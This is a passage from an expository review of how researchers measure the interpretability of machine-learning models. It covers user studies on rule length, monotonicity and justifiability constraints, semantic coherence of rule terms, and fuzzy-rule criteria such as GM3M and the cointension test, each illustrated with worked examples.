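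To test this last explanation, Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the experiment with extra screening questions about "and". For quality of living, the preference for longer rules disappeared, with τ falling from 0.20 to −0.03. For mushrooms, τ fell only from 0.37 to 0.28. Misreading "and" may explain the quality of living result but not the mushroom result. The screening also changed who took part, since the share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for quality of living and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who remained may have been more careful readers in general, so we can't attribute the whole change to their understanding of "and".

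A third experiment tested whether people also neglect sample size when they judge learned rules, as psychologists had found decades earlier in other tasks. Participants again judged pairs of rules about films, but this time they were told how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right for 518 of the 995 films it covered, or 52%. Another was right for 29 of 55, or 53%, a slightly higher percentage based on far fewer films.

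When participants had this information, they found rules with higher percentages more plausible (τ = 0.24), but the number of films still made no significant difference. Kliegr and colleagues recommend frequencies such as "80 out of 100" because people make fewer errors with them than with percentages, but the participants here saw both and still showed no sign of considering sample size. Longer rules often cover fewer cases and fit them better, so people may prefer them for a better fit that should make them more cautious.

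Experts can also reject short rules. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Igor Kononenko in which physicians found the rules from a decision tree too short. The physicians preferred a model that gave a weight to every attribute and separated evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it. As with the fever tree, we don't know whether they would have applied the longer explanation more accurately.

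### Where the results still conflict

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear if we sort the results by outcome. In the table below, a larger model is one with more leaves, rules, features or operations, depending on the study.

| Outcome | Worse with larger models | No clear effect | Better with larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct application | Huysmans and colleagues; Slack and colleagues; Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Piltaver and colleagues; Lage and colleagues | |
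| Response time | Huysmans and colleagues; Piltaver and colleagues; Lage and colleagues | | |
| Stated ease or satisfaction | Piltaver and colleagues; Lage and colleagues; Allahyari and Lavesson (contact lenses) | | Allahyari and Lavesson (labour contracts) |
| Plausibility | | Fürnkranz and colleagues (traffic, films) | Fürnkranz and colleagues (mushrooms, quality of living) |

None of these studies found that people applied larger models more accurately or more quickly. The results in favour of larger models all concern what people said they understood or believed. The people who preferred long rules about mushrooms might well have made more mistakes with them, so their preference is compatible with the business students' difficulties.

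The disagreement over labour contracts is harder to resolve because both studies measured how easy people found the models to understand. Students found larger models about labour contracts easier, yet over 90% of the participants in Piltaver and colleagues' survey found a tree with 4 leaves easier than one with 10. Prior knowledge alone can't explain this, since the survey's trees were about animals, which people also know about. Those trees were closely related versions of one tree, while the labour models came from different algorithms, so the students may have preferred the larger models for their features rather than their size. Testing this would require varying size and choice of features separately on both subjects.

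The results on plausibility also vary by subject matter. Rule length mattered for mushrooms but not for films, although the question and the method were the same. A measure that only counts conditions can't explain this difference. Experts' knowledge can also affect which rules they accept. Neurologists, for example, preferred rules that agreed with what they knew about the direction of an effect.

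How much these studies show about meaning depends on the features they use. The alien rules are good for isolating the effect of form, but for the same reason they can't show how a reader's knowledge changes that effect. The apartments, animals and mushrooms have real features, but most of these comparisons varied size or presentation, not what the features meant. Only the comparison between meaningful and meaningless names keeps the tree fixed and changes its words. Comparing labour contracts with contact lenses varies readers' familiarity, but it also changes the data and the models.

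### A formula fitted to people's answers

Bibal and Frénay suggested using survey results to build better heuristics. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues did this for mathematical formulas in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). They wanted to improve symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits the data. Such programs often look for formulas that are both short and accurate, on the assumption that short formulas are easier to understand.

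They surveyed 334 people about formulas of different kinds. Some questions asked what a formula would give for particular inputs, and others asked how its output would behave as one variable changed. They then used regression to predict how well people would do from properties of the formula, with a penalty that discouraged large coefficients. The result was a simple linear model:

M = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5nₒ − 3.4nₙ − 4.5n_c.

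A higher score means a formula should be easier to interpret. Here ℓ is the size of the formula, counting every variable, constant and operation; nₒ is the number of operations; nₙ is the number of operations other than basic arithmetic, such as logarithms and sines; and n_c is the number of times one of these is applied directly to the result of another.

The bank's formula debts − income + 20 has three variables or constants and two operations, so ℓ = 5 and nₒ = 2. It has no logarithms or similar functions. Its score is

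79.1 − 0.2 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 77.1.

Replacing debts with log(debts) raises ℓ to 6, nₒ to 3 and nₙ to 1, and lowers the score by 4.1 points to 73.0. Adding another variable with a plus sign instead would lower the score by only 0.9, even though it adds two symbols to the formula and the logarithm adds one. The formula with the logarithm is therefore simpler by an ordinary symbol count, but the survey suggests that people would do better with the extra variable.

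This is an improvement on choosing the weights by intuition. Virgolin and colleagues also used the score to guide a symbolic regression program on 13 problems. For the same balance between accuracy and interpretability, the program found formulas at least as accurate as those from a version that minimised size. The researchers judged these formulas to be arguably more interpretable too, but a second survey would be needed to confirm their assessment.

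People's answers determined the coefficients, but the inputs are still four counts. If we replace debts and income with the last two digits of the application number, the score is still 77.1. More answers to the same survey could make the coefficients more precise, but this replacement would still leave the score unchanged, because none of the four counts measures what a variable means.

The score also doesn't account for what a reader recognises. A chemist will recognise the negative logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions at once as pH, the usual measure of acidity. The score subtracts the same 3.4 points for that logarithm as for the logarithm of an application number.

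## Scoring a model against domain knowledge

A formula can take meaning into account only if someone supplies it. One way is to turn what experts know about a subject into conditions that a model should meet, then count how many the model violates. This count would expose the reversed version of the bank's tree, which has as many nodes as the original but predicts default for applicants with small debts.

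### Monotonicity constraints

Experts often know the direction of an effect better than its size. An oncologist may be unable to say how much the risk of lung cancer rises with each year of age, but will be confident that it shouldn't fall. A monotonicity constraint turns this into a requirement on the prediction function f. If two patients x and x′ differ only in age and x′ is older, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′).

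The inequality is reversed when a feature should lower the prediction, as income should when a bank predicts default. Vloothuis and Duivesteijn (2024), in *RMI-RRG*, give the example of two mortgage applicants whose data differ only in income. It would be strange for the lender to approve only the one who earns less.

Constraints on several features let us compare two patients only if one is at least as high as the other on all of those features and they match on the rest. Constraints on age and smoking therefore don't determine whether a 50-year-old smoker or a 70-year-old non-smoker should have the higher predicted risk.

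Suppose a tree predicts the risk of lung cancer from age and years of smoking, both of which should raise it:

| Leaf | Age | Years of smoking | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 60 | up to 20 | low |
| B | up to 60 | more than 20 | high |
| C | over 60 | up to 30 | low |
| D | over 60 | more than 30 | high |

To check the tree, we compare each high-risk leaf with each low-risk leaf. A pair contains a violation if someone in the low-risk leaf could be at least as old as someone in the high-risk leaf and have smoked for at least as long. B and A pass, as do D and C, because the low-risk patients have smoked for less time. D and A pass because everyone in A is younger. But B and C violate the constraint on age. Among patients who have smoked for 25 years, the tree classifies a 55-year-old as high risk and a 65-year-old as low risk.

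A reader could easily miss this, because each half of the tree makes sense by itself. Changing the threshold from 30 years to 15 removes the violation but leaves the number of nodes, the depth and the number of conditions the same.

This method doesn't work for a model that adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained such models on data from 85,432 men with prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. To check the effect of tumour stage, they set every test patient's stage to the same value, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each stage. The average should only fall as the stage rises, but it went up and down. Averaging can also hide violations, because predictions that wrongly rise with stage for some patients can be offset by falling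 predictions for others.

### Hard and soft constraints

Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more justifiable than another if it violates fewer of the constraints that follow from the user's prior knowledge. They distinguish hard constraints, which a model must satisfy, from soft ones, which it should preferably satisfy.

A learning algorithm can enforce a hard constraint by rejecting every model that violates it. With soft constraints, it can instead minimise

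error(m) + λv(m),

where v(m) is the number of violations in model m and λ is the penalty for each. Suppose the best tree without violations is wrong for 10% of patients, and a tree with one violation is wrong for 8%. The algorithm chooses the second tree if λ is below 0.02 and the first if λ is above it. Someone still has to decide how many errors a violation is worth.

### Two neurologists and 32 decision lists

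In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) tested whether such violations matter to experts. They used the results of two common screening tests for dementia, in which patients answer questions such as what the date is and try to remember an address. Practitioners usually add up the errors and compare the total with a threshold. Pazzani and colleagues wanted rules that used the individual answers and the patient's age, sex and education.

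Their program, FOCL, produced ordered lists of short rules, but some of the conditions made no medical sense. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education, didn't know the date and couldn't name a nearby street. The next rule in the list treated being over 86 as a sign that a patient was normal.

To prevent this, they declared the expected direction of each feature, and FOCL discarded any condition that went against it. For example, a rule for normal patients could require fewer than a certain number of errors, but never more than a certain number. If every condition in an ordered list points in the expected direction, the whole list satisfies the constraints, so there is no need to compare pairs of cases, as there is with a tree.

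The constraints had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 90.7% with them and 90.6% without, averaged over 50 divisions of the data. Lists without constraints had 4.65 conditions on average, of which 2.13 were violations, and lists with constraints had 4.30. The usual criteria of accuracy and length therefore gave little reason to prefer either kind of list.

Pazzani and colleagues then printed 16 lists of each kind on separate sheets and showed them to two neurologists in random order. The neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

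| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with violations | 0.433 | 0.623 |
| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

Both neurologists rated the constrained lists significantly higher. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew its goal was comprehensible rules, which could have influenced the ratings. The second had no connection to the project and didn't know its goals, yet this neurologist's ratings correlated more strongly with violations.

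Pazzani and colleagues give the correlations without signs. The averages imply that ratings fell as violations rose, but we can't tell whether the first neurologist preferred shorter or longer lists. FOCL had already made all the lists short, which makes the weak correlations with size less surprising. A neurologist who doesn't care whether a list has four conditions or six might still refuse to use one with 60.

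The second neurologist's average of 2.38 out of 10 suggests that satisfying the constraints was far from enough. One of the constrained lists classified everyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however many questions they got wrong. This agrees with the expectation that impairment becomes less likely with education, but a doctor is unlikely to want to ignore wrong answers when screening highly educated patients.

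A 2001 study by the same researchers, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, added data on the risk of intellectual disability. Rules with constraints were again at least as accurate, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

### A score for justifiability

Counting violations treats a fault that affects one patient in a thousand the same as one that affects half of them. *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues, 2011) proposes a more graduated metric and treats justifiability as a third criterion alongside accuracy and comprehensibility. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the metric as essentially a weighted sum over the variables. For each variable, it uses the fraction of cases in which the model needs that variable to distinguish the classes.

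A simplified score, which is not the exact formula of Martens and colleagues, illustrates how such a sum can work:

J = 1 − Σ wⱼvⱼ.

Here vⱼ is the share of cases in which changing feature j alone would move the prediction in the wrong direction. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and reflect how much the experts care about each feature.

In the lung cancer tree, age affects the prediction only for patients who have smoked for more than 20 and up to 30 years. Suppose they make up 15% of all patients. Growing older moves every one of them from high risk to low, so v is 0.15 for age. It is 0 for smoking, which always works in the expected direction. If both features have a weight of 0.5, the score is

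J = 1 − (0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.925.

We could also divide by the number of patients for whom age makes any difference. Then v is 1 for age, because the tree gets the direction wrong whenever it uses age, and J drops to 0.5. The first version is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how many patients the fault affects, and the second to a researcher who wants to know whether the model has learned anything sensible about age.

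Both versions give a perfect score to a model that predicts low risk for everyone, because changing a feature never moves its prediction in the wrong direction. Fürnkranz and colleagues say that such a model will hardly be justifiable, but under their definition no model can be more justifiable, because this one has zero violations. Experts would also have to require that age and smoking affect the prediction.

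The tree that predicts default from digits of the application number has no violations either, because nobody expects those digits to raise or lower the risk. Experts can address this case by stating other kinds of knowledge. Martens and colleagues' taxonomy of constraints includes preferences for groups of variables, so a bank could prefer financial features to administrative ones.

### Choosing the constraints

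All of this assumes experts can say what they expect. Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect a patient's chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They looked for features that most clinicians agreed on, discussed these with a clinical colleague, and settled on constraints for nine of the model's 23 features, including age, tumour stage and other illnesses. A score based on these constraints would ignore how the model uses the other 14.

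Researchers who choose constraints by common sense don't always agree. For a widely used diabetes dataset, Vloothuis and Duivesteijn found one paper that constrained four features and another that constrained six, and they chose five themselves. The same model could therefore violate one team's constraints and satisfy another's.

Some researchers avoid such judgements by measuring how consistently the outcome rises or falls with each feature in the data, and imposing a constraint if the result exceeds a threshold. Vloothuis and Duivesteijn asked the researchers behind one such threshold why they had chosen it, and learned that there was no substantial reason. Vloothuis and Duivesteijn's own procedure combines such measurements with a literature review.

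Constraints derived from data can help an algorithm learn, but they are a poor substitute for domain knowledge when scoring a model's justifiability. If errors in the records made older patients appear healthier, the constraint would be that risk falls with age, and a model that avoided this mistake would score lower.

### Coherence between the words of a rule

Scoring the names of features takes less work than collecting expectations about the features. In *Learning Semantically Coherent Rules*, Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen (2014) introduced a rule learner that scores these names. Like other programs of its type, it finds one rule, sets aside the examples the rule covers, and looks for the next. When it adds conditions to a rule, it also considers their semantic coherence, or how closely related their terms are. Researchers score the words of automatically generated topics in a similar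 way.

Mahya and Fürnkranz (2025), in *Extraction of Semantically Coherent Rules from Interpretable Models*, continue this work and explain how to compute the similarity of two terms. They place the terms in a hierarchy that runs from general concepts to specific ones, using WordNet, a database of word meanings, and ConceptNet, a network of everyday knowledge. The similarity of terms a and b is

sim(a, b) = 2d(c) / (d(a) + d(b)),

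where d is a term's depth in the hierarchy and c is the most specific concept that includes both terms. Suppose "income" and "debt" are at depth 6 and both fall under "personal finances" at depth 5. Their similarity is 10/12, or about 0.83. If "shoe size" is also at depth 6 but shares only the top concept with "income", at depth 1, the similarity is 2/12, or about 0.17.

Mahya and Fürnkranz's program starts with several rule sets that other algorithms have learned from the same data. It groups the features by their distance in the hierarchy and builds new rules one condition at a time, balancing how well a rule predicts against how similar its terms are. The new rules were more coherent and less complex than the originals, and about as accurate. But Mahya and Fürnkranz measured coherence with the same similarity score the program used to build the rules, which they regard as an indirect sign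 of understandability. Testing with readers would be needed to find out whether the new rules help them.

A rule may not always make more sense to readers when its terms are more closely related. Mahya and Fürnkranz give "married" and "wife" as the conditions of a highly coherent rule for predicting a high salary, but "married" adds nothing because every wife is married. One of their examples of low coherence is a rule that combines being married, being at least 44 and having a master's degree. Many readers would find it natural that age and education both affect salary, even though the words have little to do with each other.

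Word similarity also doesn't capture the direction of an effect. A rule that predicts default for people with high incomes and small debts is as coherent by this measure as one that predicts it for people with low incomes and large debts. A rule about the third and last digits of an application number would probably score very well, since two digits of the same number are about as closely related as features can be.

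### Surprising truths

Experts can also be wrong, or right in general but wrong about a particular hospital. Suppose a hospital sends all patients over 75 with a certain infection to a specialist ward, where they survive more often than 70-year-old patients elsewhere. A model that predicts this correctly violates the constraint that survival shouldn't rise with age. The violation lowers its justifiability score, and if the constraint were hard, the algorithm could never return the model, no matter how many patients supported the finding.

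This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a model to learn something new. Pazzani and colleagues acknowledge that violations might lead to new insights if researchers try to explain them, and say they would tolerate violations that were necessary for accuracy. They argue that the violations in the dementia rules were unnecessary, since the constrained lists were just as accurate.

They give two reasons why an algorithm might include a false condition anyway. When FOCL adds the last conditions to a rule, it uses only data from the few patients who meet the earlier ones, and in such a small group a useless condition can look informative by chance. Several conditions may also be about equally informative, so the program may pick one that makes no sense over one that does. In an earlier study, Murphy and Pazzani had searched for every decision tree that fitted a set of 20 examples and found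 more than 25,000. When so many models fit the data, choosing one that agrees with the experts may not make the fit any worse.

Vallon and colleagues found the same with much more data. Their models scored 0.77 both with and without constraints on a standard measure of accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. With only 100 or 200 training patients, the constrained models were more accurate. Both teams also reversed their constraints, for example by requiring the model to rate older patients as healthier. This made the prostate cancer models significantly less accurate at every sample size and lowered the accuracy of the dementia rules to 88.1%.

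This is good evidence that the experts were mostly right about these diseases, but weaker evidence that the constraints suppressed nothing true. Reversing all the dementia constraints lowered performance by only about 2.5 percentage points, so a single mistaken constraint could easily go unnoticed. If the specialist ward treats 1% of the hospital's patients, a model that is wrong about all of them loses at most one percentage point of accuracy.

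Soft constraints are a better answer. Pazzani and colleagues planned a version of FOCL that would prefer conditions without violations but accept one with a violation if nothing else was informative enough. It could then keep a surprising pattern with strong support in the data, but would usually replace one that rests on a few patients with a more sensible condition. However, this protects the pattern only during learning. The finished model still contains a violation, so it gets a lower justifiability score than a model that missed the pattern.

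The hospital can avoid this by treating violations as things to investigate. A doctor who looked into the odd result for patients over 75 would soon discover the specialist ward, and could then decide whether to remove the constraint. This keeps the main benefit of writing down expectations, but the hospital can no longer assume that a model with fewer violations is always better.

### Agreement and understanding

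Pazzani and colleagues present consistency with existing knowledge as one factor that makes a model comprehensible. But they asked the neurologists how willing they would be to follow the rules, which measures acceptance rather than comprehension. As with the fever tree, doctors may understand a rule that treats not knowing the date as a sign of health, and reject it for that reason.

Violations could still make a model harder to use. A doctor might mistake the date condition for a misprint and apply it in reverse, or forget it sooner than a condition that makes sense. The neurologists rated the lists without applying them to patients, so their answers can't show whether this happens.

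Clinicians won't necessarily accept a model because it agrees with stated knowledge, either. Vallon and colleagues showed each of six clinicians pairs of charts for 36 patients, 216 patients in all. One chart in each pair came from a constrained model and the other from an unconstrained one. Each chart showed the five features that most influenced the prediction and whether they raised or lowered it. The clinicians didn't know how the models differed. They judged the constrained model's prediction better in 47.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they had no clear preference.

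Clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two models explained a patient's prediction more differently. Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart if the difference is large enough. The effect was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but only one clinician judged each patient, and each model was trained on only 400 patients.

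The contrast with the neurologists may be due to the form of the explanation. The neurologists read the actual rules and could see a condition that pointed the wrong way. A chart for a single 65-year-old patient shows how much age contributed to his prediction, but not what the model would have predicted if he had been 75. A clinician therefore could not tell from the chart, even after studying it carefully, that the model violates the constraint on age.

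## Scoring meaning in fuzzy rule systems

A fuzzy rule system describes the values of its features in words, as in "if income is low and debts are high", and defines each of these words with a mathematical function. Researchers can therefore ask whether the function for "low" matches what a reader means by the word. A decision tree uses words only to name its features, so the question doesn't arise for a test such as "income below 30,000", where the reader sees the number itself.

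### Words as functions

An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't. A fuzzy set contains things to a degree between 0 and 1, and its membership function gives the degree for each value. A common shape is a triangle that starts at a, peaks at b and ends at c:

μ(x) = (x − a) / (b − a) if a ≤ x < b

μ(x) = (c − x) / (c − b) if b ≤ x ≤ c

μ(x) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank describes incomes from 0 to 80,000 as low, medium or high. Membership in "medium" is a triangle that rises from 0 to 1 between incomes of 0 and 40,000, then falls back to 0 at 80,000. Membership in "low" falls from 1 to 0 between incomes of 0 and 40,000, and membership in "high" rises from 0 to 1 between 40,000 and 80,000. An income of 10,000 is then low to degree 0.75 and medium to degree 0.25. The three sets form a fuzzy partition of the possible incomes.

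The bank divides debts from 0 to 20,000 in the same way, with "medium" peaking at 10,000, so debts of 18,000 are high to degree 0.8. It has these two fuzzy rules:

1. If income is low and debts are high, the risk of default is high.
2. If income is medium and debts are high, the risk of default is medium.

A common choice is to take the smaller of the two degrees for "and". For an applicant with an income of 10,000 and debts of 18,000, the first rule holds to degree 0.75 and the second to degree 0.25. If "high risk" centres on 80% and "medium risk" on 40%, the system can weight the two conclusions by these degrees:

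(0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40%) / (0.75 + 0.25) = 70%.

A small raise would lower this risk slightly, whereas a rule with a fixed threshold either ignores a raise or reverses its prediction.

The printed rules don't show where the triangles lie. Alonso, Castiello and Mencar point out in *Interpretability of Fuzzy Systems* that the assignment of words to fuzzy sets is in principle arbitrary. The bank could attach "low" to incomes around 70,000, and the rules would read the same.

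Interpretability was a minor concern while experts wrote the rules and chose the membership functions themselves. According to Alonso and colleagues, researchers from 1965 to 1990 assumed that fuzzy systems were interpretable by nature and published little on the question. In the 1990s they began to learn rules from data, which made the systems more accurate but much harder to read, and some argued that a fuzzy model is interpretable only if someone designs it carefully. Most of the proposed measures of interpretability date from after 2000.

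Some specialists still think the field's claims are too strong. In a section on "the myth of interpretability", *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017) argues that functions learned from data may not correspond to any meaningful word, let alone one that different users understand the same way. Showing users the functions may overload them with technical detail, but showing only the words depends on somebody having found the right ones.

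### Complexity and semantics

Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera (2011), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Fuzzy Rule-Based Systems*, classify the field's measures by whether they concern complexity or semantics, and by whether they apply to the rule base (the set of rules) or to the fuzzy partitions.

| | Rule base | Fuzzy partition |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Number of rules; number of conditions | Number of membership functions; number of features |
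| Semantics | Consistency of rules; rules fired at the same time; transparency of rule structure; cointension | Coverage; normalisation; distinguishability; complementarity; distance from earlier definitions |

The top row contains the familiar size measures, which most of the reviewed papers use. The review found no widely accepted measure for either cell in the bottom row.

Two of the measures for rule bases are consistency and the number of rules that fire at once. A rule base is consistent if rules with similar conditions have similar conclusions. A rule fires if its conditions hold to a degree above zero, so both of the bank's rules fire for the applicant above. When fewer rules fire at once, it is easier to see which of them produced the result.

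"Semantics" here refers to the membership functions and what the system does with them, not directly to what a reader has in mind. One semantic measure, for example, counts the rules that fire. Unlike a count of conditions, it can change when someone widens the triangular membership functions, even if the text of the rules stays the same. But if we rename income and debts as V17 and V42, the same rules fire for the same applicants, so the count doesn't change.

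### Coverage, distinguishability and order

The best-known semantic criteria for a partition are constraints on its functions.

Coverage requires every possible value to belong to at least one of the fuzzy sets. If "low" ended at 15,000 and "medium" began at 20,000, an income of 18,000 would have no description, and no rule about income could apply to it. Alonso and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which every value must belong to some set to at least a given degree.

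Distinguishability requires different words to refer to clearly different values. If "medium" peaked at 40,000 and "high" at 42,000, a reader would expect a contrast that hardly exists in the model.

These two constraints conflict, because widening the triangles improves coverage but makes the words harder to tell apart. Designers often compromise by having neighbouring functions cross at a degree of 0.5. In the bank's partition, for example, an income of 20,000 is both low and medium to degree 0.5.

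The sets must also follow the order of the words. If "high" peaked at 35,000 and "medium" at 40,000, an applicant could get a raise and move from a high income to a medium one.

Another constraint, normalisation, requires each set to have at least one value that belongs to it fully, so that every word has a perfect example. Complementarity requires a value's degrees of membership across the sets to add up to about 1, as they do for the bank.

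Bodenhofer and Bauer (2005), in *Interpretability of Linguistic Variables*, complained that researchers had mostly equated interpretability with heuristic assumptions about the shape and overlap of membership functions, and set out to give a more formal account. The constraints exclude some partitions that would confuse any reader, but a partition can satisfy them without its labels meaning what the words suggest. Suppose the bank multiplies all the income figures in its partition by ten, so that "medium" peaks at 400,000. The partition still satisfies coverage, distinguishability and order, yet an income of 40,000 is now "low" to degree 0.9.

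One constraint that Alonso and colleagues list does depend on the subject matter. If a value has a special meaning, such as the freezing point of water or normal body temperature, some fuzzy set should peak exactly at that value. A medical system in which "normal temperature" peaked at 39 °C would fail this check. The check works here because doctors know what a normal temperature is, but a medium income has no comparable fixed point.

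### Measuring how far a word has moved

Researchers often start with a simple partition and then let an algorithm adjust the triangles to make the predictions more accurate. This adjustment, called tuning, changes the definitions of the words but not the words themselves. *Integration of an Index to Preserve the Semantic Interpretability* (Gacto, Alcalá and Herrera, 2010) proposed an index, GM3M, that measures how closely the tuned definitions match the original ones.

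Each corner of a triangle may move only a limited distance. The peak b may move at most halfway towards a or c, and a and c have similar limits. GM3M then compares each original triangle (a, b, c) with its tuned version (a′, b′, c′) in three ways.

The first measure, δ, concerns the position of the peak. Let I be half the width of the interval in which the peak may move. Then

δ = 1 − max |b − b′| / I,

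where the maximum is over all the triangles.

The second, γ, concerns symmetry. Let q = (b − a) / (c − b) be the ratio of the left side of the original triangle to its right side, and let q′ be the same ratio after tuning. Then

γ = the smallest value of min(q, q′) / max(q, q′).

The third, ρ, compares the areas A and A′:

ρ = the smallest value of min(A, A′) / max(A, A′).

The index is the geometric mean of the three:

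GM3M = (δγρ)^(1/3).

The index is 1 if nothing has changed. Each part uses the worst triangle, so one badly distorted word lowers the index even if the others haven't moved.

Suppose tuning changes the bank's "medium income" from (0, 40, 80) to (10, 50, 80) and leaves the other triangles alone. The peak could have moved anywhere between 20 and 60, so I is 20. It has moved by 10, which makes δ = 1 − 10/20 = 0.5. The two sides were equally long before, so q is 1, and they are now 40 and 30, so q′ is 1.33 and γ is 0.75. The area has shrunk from 40 to 35, so ρ is 0.875. The index is

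(0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875)^(1/3) ≈ 0.69.

An algorithm can maximise this index while minimising prediction error and the number of rules. Gacto and colleagues tested this on nine datasets with numerical outcomes. In one example, the solution with the highest index was about 37% better on test data than the untuned system. Its index was close to 1, so fairly small changes to the definitions were enough for a large improvement.

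Across the datasets, the most accurate solutions found by searching for accuracy and a high index together also had lower test errors than those found by tuning for accuracy alone. The researchers attribute this to a better search among the many possible adjustments. The two methods used different search algorithms, so we can't credit the index with the whole improvement.

GM3M depends heavily on the starting partition. Gacto and colleagues say that an expert should supply it if possible, because the meaning of the words depends on the problem and on the person judging it. But in their experiments, they divided each variable's range into evenly spaced triangles. In that case, GM3M measures how close a word has stayed to an arbitrary definition.

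If one of the bank's customers earns 800,000, even spacing puts the peak of "medium income" at 400,000. Tuning might move the peak down to 200,000, which is as far as the limits allow and closer to what most people mean. But δ is then 0, which makes the whole index 0, the worst possible score.

The remedy is to start with definitions that users accept. *Interpretable fuzzy systems for forward osmosis desalination* (2025) reports that a system with expert-guided partitions predicted about as well as one that derived its fuzzy sets from clusters in the data. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019), a survey, describes a 2013 approach called meaning preservation, in which each word must have the same meaning in the system as it does for the user.

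A bank could ask its loan officers what they mean by a "medium" income. If 15 out of 20 call an income of 50,000 medium, the bank could set that income's degree of membership in "medium" to 0.75, and repeat the question for other incomes. GM3M would then measure the distance from what the officers mean. Applicants, or officers in a more expensive city, would probably give different answers, so the bank would still have to decide whose answers to use.

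### The cointension test

Fixing the words one at a time doesn't guarantee that the rules as a whole behave as a reader expects. In a term from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, two concepts are cointensive if they refer to almost the same things. Alonso and colleagues treat a fuzzy system as comprehensible only if the explicit semantics fixed by its functions and operators is cointensive with the implicit semantics a user infers from reading the rules. Gacto and colleagues' taxonomy instead defines cointension as closeness between the model's behaviour and that of the system it models, which is more like accuracy.

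It is difficult to write down what a user infers. Mencar, Castiello and colleagues (2011), in *Interpretability assessment of fuzzy knowledge bases*, get around this by assuming only that users expect the rules to obey the basic laws of logic. They call this expectation the logical view. Their test has four steps:

1. Read each rule as a logical proposition, in which a statement such as "income is low" is simply true or false.
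2. Use the laws of logic to simplify the propositions.
3. Turn the simplified propositions back into fuzzy rules, with the original membership functions, and run them on the data.
4. Compare the performance of the simplified rules with that of the original ones.

Suppose the bank has a classifier with these rules, and the rule that holds to the highest degree makes the prediction:

1. If income is low and debts are low, predict default.
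2. If income is low and debts are medium, predict default.
3. If income is low and debts are high, predict default.
4. If income is medium or high, predict repaid.

Debts have to be low, medium or high, so logic lets us replace the first three rules with "if income is low, predict default".

An applicant has an income of 18,000 and debts of 15,000. The income is low to degree 0.55 and medium to degree 0.45, and the debts are medium and high to degree 0.5 each. In the original system, the second and third rules hold to degree 0.5 and the fourth to degree 0.45, so the system predicts that the applicant will default. In the simplified system, the new rule holds to degree 0.55, and the prediction is the same.

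Suppose tuning has narrowed the functions for debts, so that 15,000 is both medium and high to degree 0.3. The second and third rules then hold only to degree 0.3, and the original system predicts "repaid". The simplified system doesn't use debts, so it still predicts "default".

A loan officer who reads the original rules would conclude that debts make no difference when income is low. The tuned system treats this applicant differently because the amount owed falls between two of its words for debt. If many applicants are like this, the simplified rules will perform much worse than the original ones. A large drop in performance therefore means the original system's accuracy depends on details of its membership functions that contradict what its words imply.

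A strict coverage check would also find this gap. Unlike that check, the cointension test includes how the system combines its rules, so it can detect conflicts that don't come from any one partition.

Mencar and colleagues applied the test to existing fuzzy classifiers that different learning methods had produced from one well-known dataset. Some of the classifiers failed, although structural criteria rated them as interpretable. This is direct evidence that a model can have few, short rules and well-shaped functions and still not behave as the rules suggest.

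Castiello, Fanelli and Mencar (2011), in *Assessment of semantic cointension of fuzzy rule-based classifiers in a medical context*, applied the test to classifiers they had built to predict the course of immunoglobulin A nephropathy, a kidney disease. They chose classifiers that were already highly interpretable by structural standards. They conclude that the test allows a further assessment based on meaning, which takes account of the whole process of inference. The test still compares one rule base with another, so the result doesn't depend on what a kidney specialist would conclude from the rules.

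Researchers can also design classifiers to satisfy the logical view from the start. In *Design of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with semantic cointension* (2011), Mencar and colleagues combined Espresso, a fast program for simplifying logical expressions, with a program that learns fuzzy rules. They report good accuracy and rules simple enough to read.

### Logic without the reader's concepts

Comparing performance is a slightly indirect way to compare behaviour. If the original and simplified rules each misclassify 10 of 100 applicants, their accuracy is the same, but they could be wrong about different people and so disagree on 20 applicants. Counting disagreements would be a stricter test and would not require correct labels.

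The words themselves pose a larger problem. Suppose the bank swaps "low income" and "high income" everywhere but leaves the functions where they are. The rules now read "if income is high, predict default", but the program still applies them to people who earn little. The simplification still works, because the laws of logic don't depend on what "low" and "high" mean. Both versions of the system make the same predictions as before, so the test result can't change, even though every reader would now misunderstand the rules.

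In their paper on design, Mencar and colleagues describe cointension as necessary for interpretability, and obedience to logic as only part of cointension, so they don't claim that the test covers everything a user knows. On this reading, failing the test is more informative than passing it, because someone who draws a valid conclusion from the rules and gets a wrong prediction has been misled, whatever they mean by "low".

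Even a failure depends on an assumption about readers. Simplifying the bank's rules required treating each debt as definitely low, medium or high. A loan officer who knows that these words are vague might accept that debts of 15,000 fit none of them well, and not be surprised if the system gave no clear answer there. Experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues also suggested that people don't always read "and" as logicians do. The logical view may describe a careful reader better than an ordinary one.

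### Asking users about the criteria

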